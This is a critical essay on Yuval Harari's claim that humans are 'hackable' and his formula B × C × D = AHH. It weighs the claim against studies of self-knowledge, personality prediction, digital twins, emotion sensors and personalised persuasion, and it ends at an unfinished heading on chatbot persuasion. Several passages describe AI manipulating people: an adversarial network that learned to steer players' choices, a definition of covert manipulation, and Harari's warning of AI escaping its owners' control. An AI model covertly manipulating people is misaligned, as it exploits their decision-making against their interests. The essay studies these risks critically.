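# Harari's claim that humans are hackable animals, and his formula B × C × D = AHH

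## What Harari claims and how the claim has changed

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *Nexus*. His books have sold more than 50 million copies, according to *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview in the newspaper El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026).

Since at least 2017 Harari has argued that governments and companies are learning to "hack" human beings. In *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019), a report by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI) on a public conversation, he explains that this means making "an algorithm that understands me better than I understand myself", which can then manipulate, enhance or replace the person. His shorthand for how an outsider gets this ability is the equation B × C × D = AHH, where B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and AHH is the ability to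 hack humans.

Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. Organisms, humans included, work like algorithms. Feelings and choices are biochemical processes.
2. An outsider with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data can read those processes.
3. Whoever reads a person better than that person does can predict and steer what the person feels and decides.
4. Free choice therefore loses its authority in markets, elections and private life, and the authority passes to algorithms or to whoever owns them.

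Harari's standard for hacking a person is knowing them better than they know themselves, not knowing them perfectly. He sometimes uses a different standard. In Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), the transcript of a talk about that book, he says that Amazon's algorithm "will just have to be better than the average human" at making decisions before people defer to it. A system can meet this second standard without knowing much about anybody, so people may hand over decisions without having been hacked. Google Maps, his own example in the same talk, beats a driver's gut feeling because it has information about the traffic, and it needs almost none about the driver.

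### Organisms as algorithms

The first step comes from *Homo Deus*, where Harari writes that every animal is "an assemblage of organic algorithms shaped by natural selection" and that he sees no reason to think such algorithms can do things machines will never match (reproduced on the blog An Anthology of Thought & Emotion, 2017). At the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, Switzerland, he called this "the big insight of modern life sciences", according to TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018).

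This insight is contested. *Are We Algorithms?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an algorithm is properly a clearly defined list of instructions, whereas feelings depend on a body and a situation. It adds that researchers can simulate some emotional responses, but simulating a thing does not show what it is. The essay also complains that Harari appeals to "the best scientists in the world" on a question where the sciences of the mind disagree. In *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2018) made a related complaint about the Davos speech, writing that Harari confuses the map with the territory. He argued that nobody is going to monitor some 85 billion neurons and trillions of synapses, so any reading of a person will be partial.

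Both objections weaken Harari's slogan more than his argument. Meteorologists can forecast storms without deciding whether a storm is an algorithm. Harari's argument requires only that people's feelings and choices are regular enough, and leave enough traces, for an outsider to forecast them better than the person can. Gleiser roughly concedes this when he adds that governments and corporations may not need such fine detail "to do a lot of damage".

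If organisms are algorithms, everything about a person looks readable in principle, and the only open question is when. The weaker premise, that people are regular only in some ways, doesn't establish that much, so someone has to check which feelings and decisions an outsider can read, and how well. Harari's own remarks fit the weaker premise better. In the Carnegie talk he calls humans "very ignorant of the world inside us", and he worries that they will start manipulating that world before they understand it.

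### How the ingredients changed, 2017 to 2020

In his Carnegie talk of February 2017, Harari named only two of the equation's three factors, computing power and data, "especially biometric data", meaning measurements of the body. His example was the Kindle, Amazon's reading device, which already tracks the pages a reader takes slowly and where the reader gives up. With face recognition, Amazon would also learn when the reader laughs or gets bored. With sensors on or inside the body, which he expected to be possible in five to ten years, it would learn how each sentence affects the reader's blood pressure. By the end of *War and Peace*, the company would know the reader's personality type and "how to press your emotional buttons".

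Harari's speech at Davos on 24 January 2018 (World Economic Forum, *Will the Future Be Human?*) had the same two ingredients, which The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* lists as a lot of computing power and biometric data. Biology was already in the speech, but its role was secondary. According to TechTalks, Harari said that the Soviet KGB and the Spanish Inquisition had lacked "the computing power and the biological knowledge" to make sense of what was going on inside people.

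Later in 2018, Harari gave biology a more prominent place. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he warns that once someone learns to "hack and manipulate the human heart", democratic politics will turn into "an emotional puppet show". Dublin Review of Books' *World Politics*, a review of the book, describes the hackers as governments and corporations "with an understanding of biology and vast computing power". This time, data is missing from the list. Harari made the same attack on liberal beliefs in an essay in The Guardian, as The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Thinks We Should Challenge Liberal Myths* noted.

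Harari mentioned all three factors in an interview of 14 September 2018, *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?* He told Worrall (2018) that humans are "hackable and decipherable animals", and described how people gather data about themselves, computing power makes sense of the data, and understanding of "how this animal functions" grows. In a conversation that Google (2018) released as a podcast, he added that companies were still working "from the skin outwards", on what people search for, buy and visit, and that the big change would come when sensors went under the skin.

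Harari (2020) gave the fullest statement of the claim in his Davos speech of January 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*. He said the equation "might be the defining equation of life in the twenty-first century". He argued that someone with enough of all three factors could learn everyone's personality type, political views, sexual preferences, mental weaknesses and deepest fears at once. Such a system could first predict people's decisions, then manipulate them, and eventually make those decisions for them. He said at least some corporations and governments would soon have this power, which the Gestapo and the KGB had wanted but could not have.

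### What the multiplication commits him to

Harari gives no units for B, C or D and no way to measure any of them, so nobody can calculate anything with the equation. Readers can still examine his choice to multiply the factors instead of adding them. For illustration, each factor could be scored from 0 to 10.

| Case | B | C | D | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret police with paper files | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
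| Modern surveillance state | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 19 |
| The same state with two more points of data | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | 21 |
| The same state with two more points of biology | 5 | 8 | 8 | 320 | 21 |
| Perfect computing and data, no biology | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Because Harari's formula multiplies its three factors, a high score for data adds little to the product when the scores for biology and computing are very low. This explains why the KGB's enormous archives did not let it hack anyone. Multiplication also means that adding points to the lowest score increases the product most. For the modern state, two more points of biology add 128 to the product, while two more points of data add only 48. This fits Harari's complaint at Google that everybody wanted to discuss AI when "the really important thing" was biotechnology.

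Harari would like another consequence of multiplying the terms less: enough data and computing power can make up for almost any ignorance of biology, so long as biological knowledge is not exactly zero. For example, if B is halved and D is doubled, the product stays the same.

The formula also leaves out the target's self-knowledge, which the definition of hacking sets as the threshold. If we call it S, hacking succeeds when B × C × D is greater than S. If S is 200, the modern state in the table narrowly fails, and either upgrade would make it succeed. If S is 100, it has already succeeded. Harari plainly thinks S is low. "Humans really don't know themselves very well," he said at Davos in 2018, citing as evidence the years he took to realise that he is gay. Much of the argument's force comes from this low estimate of self-knowledge.

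The equation implies that AHH is zero whenever B is zero, so a system that steers people without any biological knowledge would refute it. Harari himself gives two possible counterexamples. In 2017 he said that Amazon recommends books by following a customer "and following millions of people like you". TechTalks describes the method as comparing one person's record with everyone else's and looking for common patterns, which requires no facts about hormones or neurons. The starker example is in his 2020 speech, where he imagines somebody in San Francisco or Beijing who holds the complete personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, including their affairs and corrupt dealings, and asks whether that country is still independent. Blackmailing these people would require only the records, and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could have done it with index cards.

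Harari's answer, in effect, is to broaden what B covers. He said at Google that without biology AI "won't really go very far". As an example of the biology needed, he said a self-driving car has to tell whether the person approaching the road is 8, 18 or 80, and allow for the different ways people of those ages behave.

If that is biology, then so is a shopkeeper's knowledge that children like sweets. B now covers any regularity in behaviour, so every system that predicts people has some B, and no observation could count against the formula. The car also picks up these regularities by running computations over recorded data. C and D therefore already produce B in this wide sense, so the equation counts it twice and reduces to C × D. Harari could avoid this by limiting B to knowledge of bodies and brains. The formula could then be tested, and his own examples count against it.

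He also gave a thought experiment at Google that seems to support the narrow reading. If humans were transcendent souls who choose by free will, he said, the best possible AI would hardly matter and could not even drive a car. He may be right, but this shows only that people must be regular for a machine to predict them. B stands for biological knowledge, and the thought experiment does not show that whoever builds the machine needs any.

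A more modest version of the formula is plausible, though it is not an equation. Biological knowledge, computing power and data each help an outsider to read people, and having more of one often makes the others more useful.

### A warning that circulates as a recommendation

Some readers have taken Harari to be advocating all this. *Hackable humans*, a Substack post, recommends *21 Lessons* as a guide to the future "according to the globalists". The Sociable's article on the 2018 speech reports his warnings, then adds its own claim that "the transhuman agenda is happening now".

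The text of the 2020 speech does not support this. Harari uses the equation to warn of the rise of "digital dictatorships, that will monitor everyone all the time", and the letters AHH also serve as a cry of alarm. He then describes a twenty-first-century Stalin, and North Koreans whose bracelets reveal their anger at the leader's speeches. Afterward, he tells the audience that everyone, including the elites in the room, has an interest in preventing such regimes.

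Harari's best-known phrase comes from a sentence in which he tells people to "get used to the idea" that they are hackable animals and no longer mysterious souls. In context, he is asking people to accept this description of themselves so that they will take the threat seriously. The misreading is understandable, though, because the sentence on its own sounds like an instruction to submit.

He also doesn't oppose every use of this power. In the same speech, he says that hacking humans could bring "much better healthcare". At Google he described an AI doctor that monitors the body around the clock and finds a cancer in the liver while it is still cheap and painless to treat. Such a doctor would require the same sensors and knowledge as the bracelet.

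### From sensors to words

From 2023 Harari's emphasis shifts from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. In his speeches of 2018 and 2020, AI was mostly an instrument that somebody used. He later told a festival audience that AI is "a nonorganic intelligence", almost an alien one, and that it would take the "power to control the world" from humans (Fortune, 2023). In July 2026 he confirmed to Jiménez Barca that the central claim of *Nexus* (2024) is that AI is an agent because it makes decisions and invents things, which a knife or a power station cannot do.

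Harari also changed his account of how people can be hacked. At Davos in January 2026, he identified AI's mastery of language as the threat, because humans have defined themselves by their ability to think and to organise society with words, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). The Christian Post (2026) reported his conclusion that AI will take over anything made of words, including religions such as Christianity and Judaism. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that he repeated the claim in London that October.

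Harari gave the most detailed version of the mechanism in a lecture at Oxford. InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarizes his reasoning. He argues that people relate to themselves largely through words. Until now, all of those words came from human minds, their own or other people's. Soon machines will produce more and more of them, much as they now make most furniture. Harari doesn't think this is bad in itself, but he sees a danger when people identify with their thoughts, because whatever produces the thoughts then controls the people.

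This reverses the direction of the original argument. In the Kindle story, an outsider reads a hidden state of the body and then chooses how to influence the person. In the Oxford story, the machine supplies the sentence, and the listener takes it for his own thought. That requires no sensor, and it may not require much knowledge of the individual either, since a songwriter can get a tune stuck in a million people's heads without having met them. So the newer argument drops the biology, and it can also do without the requirement that a system know people better than they know themselves, which was the whole definition of hacking in 2019.

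Harari has given up B, at least as a necessary factor. In 2018 he said that AI without biology would not go very far, and by 2026 he was describing an AI that uses language to get all the way into people's inner lives. Biological knowledge in the narrow sense plays no part in the Oxford argument. A defender could call this a revision, since a language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed a lot about how people react, and that would count as biological knowledge by the standard of the self-driving car. But the model gets that knowledge from data by computation, so the formula still reduces to C × D. How well language models persuade people is a separate, empirical question.

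Harari's picture of the human being has changed too, though less than it first appears. In 2020 he told people that they were no longer mysterious souls. In October 2026 he urged them to ask "what am I beyond the words?", which supposes that people have something beyond words that the machine would miss. He had already left room for this in 2018, when he told Worrall that a scanner can show which neurons are firing, "but I cannot see your subjective experiences". So even when he was most confident about sensors, he expected them to read the body and its reactions, while the experience itself stayed private.

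Harari now gives two answers to the question of who does the hacking: algorithms that have escaped their owners' control, and the owners themselves. He had already raised the first possibility in the Carnegie talk, as something for the longer term, and in 2026 it is his main theme. In *HARARI’S 2030s*, a response to another of Harari's talks, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026) accepts the premise that language is ceasing to be a human tool and starting to work "as its own agent". Harari also still warns about the owners. *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview published that August in the Slovenian weekly Mladina, presents him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. The equation has no term for the hacker, so it applies equally well to a company, a dictator or a machine acting on its own.

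## Can a system know people better than they know themselves?

Harari's standard can mean three things. A system might predict a person's answers or actions more accurately than he could (prediction), detect a fact about him that he hasn't recognised (detection), or make better choices for him than he makes himself (advice). Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others, and Harari moves between them without saying so.

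Harari moves from self-knowledge to advice within a single answer in *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?*, Nicholas Thompson's transcript of the 2019 conversation at Stanford. He says that beating people's self-knowledge "is not so difficult", because most people know themselves badly and make huge mistakes in critical decisions. He then concludes that algorithms "can still be terrible" and yet take over choices about money, careers and love, as long as they are a bit less terrible than people. But self-knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions, since someone can know exactly what they want from their pension and still pick a bad fund.

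Advice is harder to test than prediction or detection. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari's strongest example is the self-driving car, which he expected to prevent perhaps 90% of traffic accidents. But such a car, like Google Maps, needs to know very little about its user. Nobody can show that an algorithm chooses spouses or careers better than people do until someone decides how to measure a better choice. Harari told the Stanford audience about a Google engineer who knew how to maximise the time people spend on an app, because he could measure it, but had no idea what maximising "human flourishing" would mean.

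### The signs Harari missed

Harari's main example of what an algorithm could detect comes from his own life. He was 21 when he realised that he was gay, and he thinks it should have been obvious at 15 or 17. "Even a very stupid AI today, will not miss it," he said at Stanford. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist sharing the stage, answered: "I'm not so sure!" Harari replied that the algorithm need not be perfect, only better than the average teenager. He then asked what would happen if advertisers or a government got the information and the teenager did not.

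Some evidence supports Harari. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of computer methods in psychology, describes a study of more than 58,000 Facebook users in which Kosinski and colleagues predicted sexuality from "likes" in more than 80% of cases.

 

For sexuality, though, a score of that kind measures how often the model can tell which is which when given one gay man and one straight man. Picking gay teenagers out of a whole school is harder. Suppose a school has 1,000 boys, 40 of them gay, and an algorithm correctly flags 80% of the gay boys and wrongly flags 20% of the others. It flags 32 gay boys and 192 straight ones, so only one in seven of the boys it flags is gay. It would probably have flagged the young Harari, but that wouldn't show that it was accurate, because an algorithm that flagged every boy would have flagged him too.

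The model also learned from adults who had already stated their sexuality, and a boy who hasn't noticed his own may leave different traces. Still, one chance in seven is well above the one in 25 that the school's average implies, and it would be news to a teenager who had never considered the question. Harari's claim about detection therefore holds only in a weak form. The model would have given him a useful hint, but it would have given the same hint to many boys to whom it didn't apply.

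### How little people know about their own choices

The low bar depends on people being poor judges of themselves, and psychologists have good evidence that they sometimes are. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had just rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

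Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%. Most people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made, with as much confidence, detail and feeling as when they explained a real one. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

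The experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, and even about what they chose. However, the stakes were tiny, and some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The experiment also did not compare participants with a machine. A camera would have kept a better record of which face each person picked, but keeping that record would not have required understanding the person.

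People also misjudge what they are going to do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted a 33% rate of AI use on a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. Anyone who knew the true average would have made a better forecast for the group, but that average would not help an outsider tell which participants would use AI.

### Facebook likes and the answer key

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, is the study people most often cite in support of Harari's slogan. Its 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire, and a computer model tried to predict their scores from their Facebook likes. The model's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Ratings from Facebook friends, who filled in a questionnaire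 about the volunteer, correlated at 0.49. Only a spouse came close to the computer, according to Stanford University (2015).

The model did better than the volunteers' friends, but it could not have done better than the volunteers themselves, because its accuracy was measured against their own answers. If a volunteer was wrong about himself, a model that judged him correctly would have scored lower for it.

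The researchers partly avoided this problem by also checking the judgments against outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's personality scores predicted some of these outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores did. This is a real result, and the closest the study comes to supporting Harari's claim. But a volunteer's personality score doesn't capture everything he knows about himself. Someone who drinks heavily may get an unremarkable score for conscientiousness and still know how much he drinks, so a fair test would have asked him directly.

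Later work has mostly found weaker links between digital traces and personality. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies) that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84% of the variation unexplained.

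Language models have since made the job easier. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models people's video diaries or recorded streams of thought. The models' personality scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know them typically do. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. The sample was just over 160 people, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*. Harari's claim depends on whether AI could outperform self-reports at predicting how relationships, health or careers turn out, which the article says nobody yet knows.

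### Simulating a particular person

Researchers now also build simulations of specific people and ask them new questions. The most thorough test is in Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The researchers then gave Claude each person's interview and survey answers, except those it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person would.

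Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again. This second round gives the simulations a human rival: how well does a person match himself?

| Method | Survey answers matched (higher is better) | Error on personality traits, scale of 1 to 5 (lower is better) | Error on economic games, scale of 0 to 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
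| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The survey questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. On these questions, the full simulation got two thirds of the way from a crude guess to the person's own consistency. An open-weight model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did better, at 75.2%.

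A system could in principle beat the 79.5%, even though it looks like a ceiling. Suppose each person has a settled view on a yes-or-no question, reports it correctly 88% of the time, and errs at random the rest of the time. Two answers from the same person would then agree about 79% of the time, while a system that always predicted the settled view would match the first answer 88% of the time. Its predictions would be a better guide to the person's opinions than his own next answer. So this test, unlike the one with Facebook likes, could have shown that Harari was right about prediction. So far, people have matched their own earlier answers more often than the system has, without trying to predict them.

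The economic games matter more for Harari's argument because they involve decisions rather than self-descriptions. In those games, using two hours of interview and a stack of surveys to predict people's choices worked no better than guessing the average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves but not how they behave when money is at stake. If that's right, a simulation built from self-reports will miss the same things people miss about themselves, which Harari expects machines to detect. Records of behaviour might not have this weakness.

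The same idea did worse in a harder test. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), an earlier project built "digital twins", simulations of 2,058 Americans based on their answers to some 500 questions. It scored the twins' accuracy at 0.72, or 0.88 relative to people's own consistency. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including whether they would share a news article or apply for a particular job.

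The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, only slightly more than simulations that had just 14 demographic facts (0.746) and a model with no information about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629. The twins did somewhat better at ranking people by how keen they would be on something, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Peng and colleagues give an example of how ranking can improve while accuracy doesn't. If two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7, their twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but gets both answers wrong.

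Part of the gap between these results probably comes from the models. Peng's main results used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, though several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better. The difference in questions probably matters more. Park's simulations predicted attitudes from other attitudes and a life story, whereas Peng tested the twins on unfamiliar experiments. Harari's hacker would face Peng's problem more often than Park's, since the point of hacking somebody is to know what he'll do in a new situation.

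Two further details favour Harari. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so less than half an hour of talk was enough for nearly the same accuracy. Published studies have also barely tested the data he worries about. *Synthetic Personalities* notes the lack of twins made from the mixed records that companies already collect through loyalty schemes and repeated surveys.

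Models can also be good at predicting how people will behave without knowing anyone in particular. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social-science experiments surprisingly well. Predicting how a thousand people will react on average is valuable and may be all a company wants, but it isn't what Harari means by hacking a person.

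### Predicting how a life turns out

Predicting answers to a questionnaire two weeks apart is a much smaller task than predicting how a life will turn out. The best-known attempt at the latter is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

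The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. They barely improved on a simple model with four variables. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to learn why, and found that events and relationships the survey hadn't recorded had shaped their lives. More data of the right kind might therefore help, but some of those events happened after data collection stopped.

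Evidence from language models does not settle the question. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) tested the models on a long-running American study of household finances and found that they provide a lot of predictive information about some economic variables and much less about others.

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan thinks such failures have a deeper cause. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, she argues that living things continually remake their surroundings, as a beaver does when it dams a stream and creates a lake that other creatures must live with. Humans do this more than any other animal, so she argues it will be "near impossible" for algorithms to predict whom people will love, how well they will do in future jobs or whether they will commit a crime.

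Her example could also support the opposite view, because beavers build dams very predictably, and people may change their surroundings in regular ways too. Her argument is stronger over long periods, when many people's changes accumulate and interact, but this also makes it harder for people to predict their own lives. Nobody asked the families in the Challenge to forecast their own evictions, and they might have done no better than the algorithms. The Challenge is good evidence that lives are hard to predict, but it doesn't show whether people or algorithms predict them better.

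### The bracelet

Harari's other famous example is a North Korean bracelet that would record blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity around the clock. If a citizen claps and smiles while listening to the leader on the radio but is angry underneath, the state would know, and he would be in the gulag the next day.

The man with the bracelet knows that he is angry and smiles to hide it, so this example doesn't show a system knowing someone better than he knows himself. The device only has to detect his anger better than the secret police can. Harari gives a clearer case of detection in Nautilus, where a man insists that he isn't angry while a system reads his heart, brain and blood pressure and rates his anger at 6.8 out of 10. Harari says that such a system can diagnose anger "in the same way you can diagnose flu".

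The comparison with flu is weaker than it looks, because a doctor can test for a virus whatever the patient says, while anger has no known equivalent to test for. Researchers training an anger detector usually have to label their data by asking people what they feel or by trying to provoke a feeling. A detector trained on people's reports gives weak grounds for rejecting what they say they feel.

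Narayanan makes the related objection that bodily signals mean little without context, since "an old enemy, a new lover, and caffeine" can all make a heart thump. Research mostly supports her. Siegel and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of bodily reactions during emotions and found no distinct pattern for anger, fear or any other emotion they examined. Facial expressions are not much more reliable. Barrett and colleagues (2019) concluded in their review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when concentrating or confused.

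Sensors do better at detecting that a person is worked up. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) fitted 15 volunteers with chest and wrist devices, had them give a speech and do mental arithmetic, and could tell stress from its absence with up to 93% accuracy. When they added amusement as a third category, accuracy dropped to about 80%. The experimenters also knew what each volunteer was reacting to, because they had arranged the conditions themselves.

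A dictator would know that too, at least in part. His officials choose the speech and the hour of the broadcast, and they could compare a citizen's reaction with that citizen's reactions to hundreds of earlier speeches, or with the neighbours' reactions to the same sentence. This supplies some of the context that Narayanan says is missing, and it makes the bracelet more plausible than her objection allows. But a racing heart could still mean anger, enthusiasm, physical pain or a reasonable fear of the bracelet itself. A regime willing to imprison innocent people could use the device anyway, and it would frighten citizens even though officials couldn't reliably tell what they felt.

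### How far the low bar helps Harari

Harari's claim requires only that a system know people better than they know themselves, which answers Gleiser's complaint that any reading of a brain will be partial. A doctor can find a tumour that the patient can't feel, and doesn't need to track neurons to do it.

The relative standard makes Harari's slogan defensible because it is easy to meet, but meeting it doesn't require the deep insight into a person that the slogan suggests. A system that knows next to nothing can meet it if the person knows even less. If an algorithm explains 5% of the variation in some outcome and the person's own forecast explains 4%, the algorithm has passed Harari's test, but it would be absurd to say that it has hacked anybody.

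The comparison also requires measuring how well people know themselves, which Harari mostly assumes is not very well. Choice blindness supports him when people explain their reasons, but Park's retest counts against him when they report their opinions. There is probably no single level of self-knowledge for a machine to exceed. A bank's software may well predict a customer's overspending better than he can, but he knows far better than the software whether he intends to leave his wife.

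This unevenness makes Narayanan's last objection the most serious. She fears that if people accept that surveillance technology knows them better than they know themselves, they will let "the algorithms gaslight us", and employers and security services will trust a score over the person in front of them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. Participants played a version of Newcomb's problem, a game in which a player can take one box or two and a predictor, here an AI, has supposedly foreseen the choice. Faith in the AI's foresight could lead players to restrict their own options, although others said they had ignored the prediction and decided for themselves. The restriction comes from the player's belief about the AI, so an AI with no special insight into the player could have the same effect.

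## Does knowing people give the power to steer them?

Harari treats manipulation as the natural next step after prediction, but you can predict what someone will do without knowing how to change it. A pollster can be almost certain that a farmer who has voted conservative for forty years will do so again. This doesn't help the other parties win his vote, because he is hard to persuade for the same reason he is easy to predict.

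To steer people, an outsider needs to know how they would respond to different treatment. A supermarket's loyalty cards show who buys nappies, but not whether a discount would sell more of them. To learn that, the supermarket has to offer the discount to some customers, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups buy. It may then raise its sales without being able to predict what any one customer will do, much as a tobacco tax reduces smoking even though the treasury doesn't know who the smokers are.

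Personal data helps a persuader choose between messages only if different messages work best on different people. Its value is then:

*average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them − average effect of the best single message*

Suppose half of a town's voters are parents and half are pensioners. A leaflet about schools moves parents by 6 points and pensioners by 2, and a leaflet about pensions does the reverse. Sending either leaflet to everyone moves the town by 4 points. Sending each group its own leaflet moves it by 6, so knowing who is who adds 2 points. If somebody then writes a leaflet that moves both groups by 7, even detailed files on the voters add nothing, because the best choice is to send everyone that leaflet.

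### Manipulated or merely matched

Researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that existing definitions draw on: the system gains from changing the person, it pursues that change systematically, the person is unaware of how it influences them, and it harms them. They use awareness to separate manipulation from persuasion, since people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them. Coercion is also open, but it works through threats. The person in Harari's 2020 speech who holds every politician's secrets would be a coercer, because blackmail works only if the victim understands the threat.

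Carroll and colleagues quote one definition that combines several of these features, under which manipulating someone means influencing his decisions deliberately and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how he makes them.

Harari's own example is harder to classify. In his 2018 Guardian essay, a reader clicks on a headline about an immigrant gang raping local women, while his neighbour clicks on one about Donald Trump preparing a nuclear strike on Iran. Both stories are fake, and each suits the prejudices of the person who clicks on it. Both people feel they clicked freely, but Harari says they have been hacked.

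Somebody has certainly deceived the neighbours, but a website that showed everyone the same false story would deceive them too, so the deception doesn't depend on knowing the reader. Matching stories to readers determines only which lie each neighbour sees. The website has steered the man if the story hardened his views or got him to vote. But if he believed the worst about immigrants before he clicked and believes it just as firmly afterwards, the website has only identified his prejudice and earned advertising money from it. Harari's example ends with the click, which is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the man was steered.

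### An opponent that learns

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the closest laboratory test of hacking in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game until it could imitate a human player. They then trained a second program, the "adversary", to steer the simulated player, and finally tested it on real people.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, when their choice earned a reward. The adversary had to make them favour a target square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that would be expected from equal rewards.

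In another game, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by reordering the symbols. This version of the adversary received no information about how the individual was playing. It put more of the rare symbols late in the game, when people in general made more mistakes.

The last game was about trust. Players chose how much money to invest with the adversary, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned generous amounts at first and then kept more and more. Another, trained to make the outcome fair, narrowed the gap between its earnings and the player's.

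In these games, predicting people's choices did make it possible to steer them, which supports Harari's claim. This worked because the training records showed how people behave after a reward and after a disappointment, so the imitation had learned what changes their choices. General knowledge of human behaviour made a large difference. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got simulated humans to choose the target only 58% of the time, while one trained on human data reached 76%. But the adversary had no information about a player's personality or history, and in the symbol game it didn't even receive the player's responses.

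The games also differ greatly from voting or choosing a career. Donnellan (2021) calls the situations "limited and unrealistic" in *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, an article from the Australian science agency where the research took place. The adversary controlled all the feedback players received and could adjust within seconds. A voter also hears from relatives, newspapers and rival parties, and most people choose a career only a few times, which gives an adversary little to learn from.

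### Advertisements matched to personality

Before chatbots, the best-known evidence for personalised persuasion came from Facebook. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues describe running advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used likes to target groups with particular personality traits, and wrote different advertisements for each. Introverts might see a beauty advertisement with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Matched advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. However, the beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people.

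Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook's software selects who sees an advertisement, favoring people who are likely to respond. The people who saw a matched advertisement may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the match. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. The objection makes the 50% figure a poor estimate of how much matching achieved, though it doesn't show that matching failed.

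Later experiments used language models to write the messages, with conflicting results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, and found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they fitted the reader's psychological profile. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested messages on controversial political issues and found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

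### What makes a chatbot persuasive

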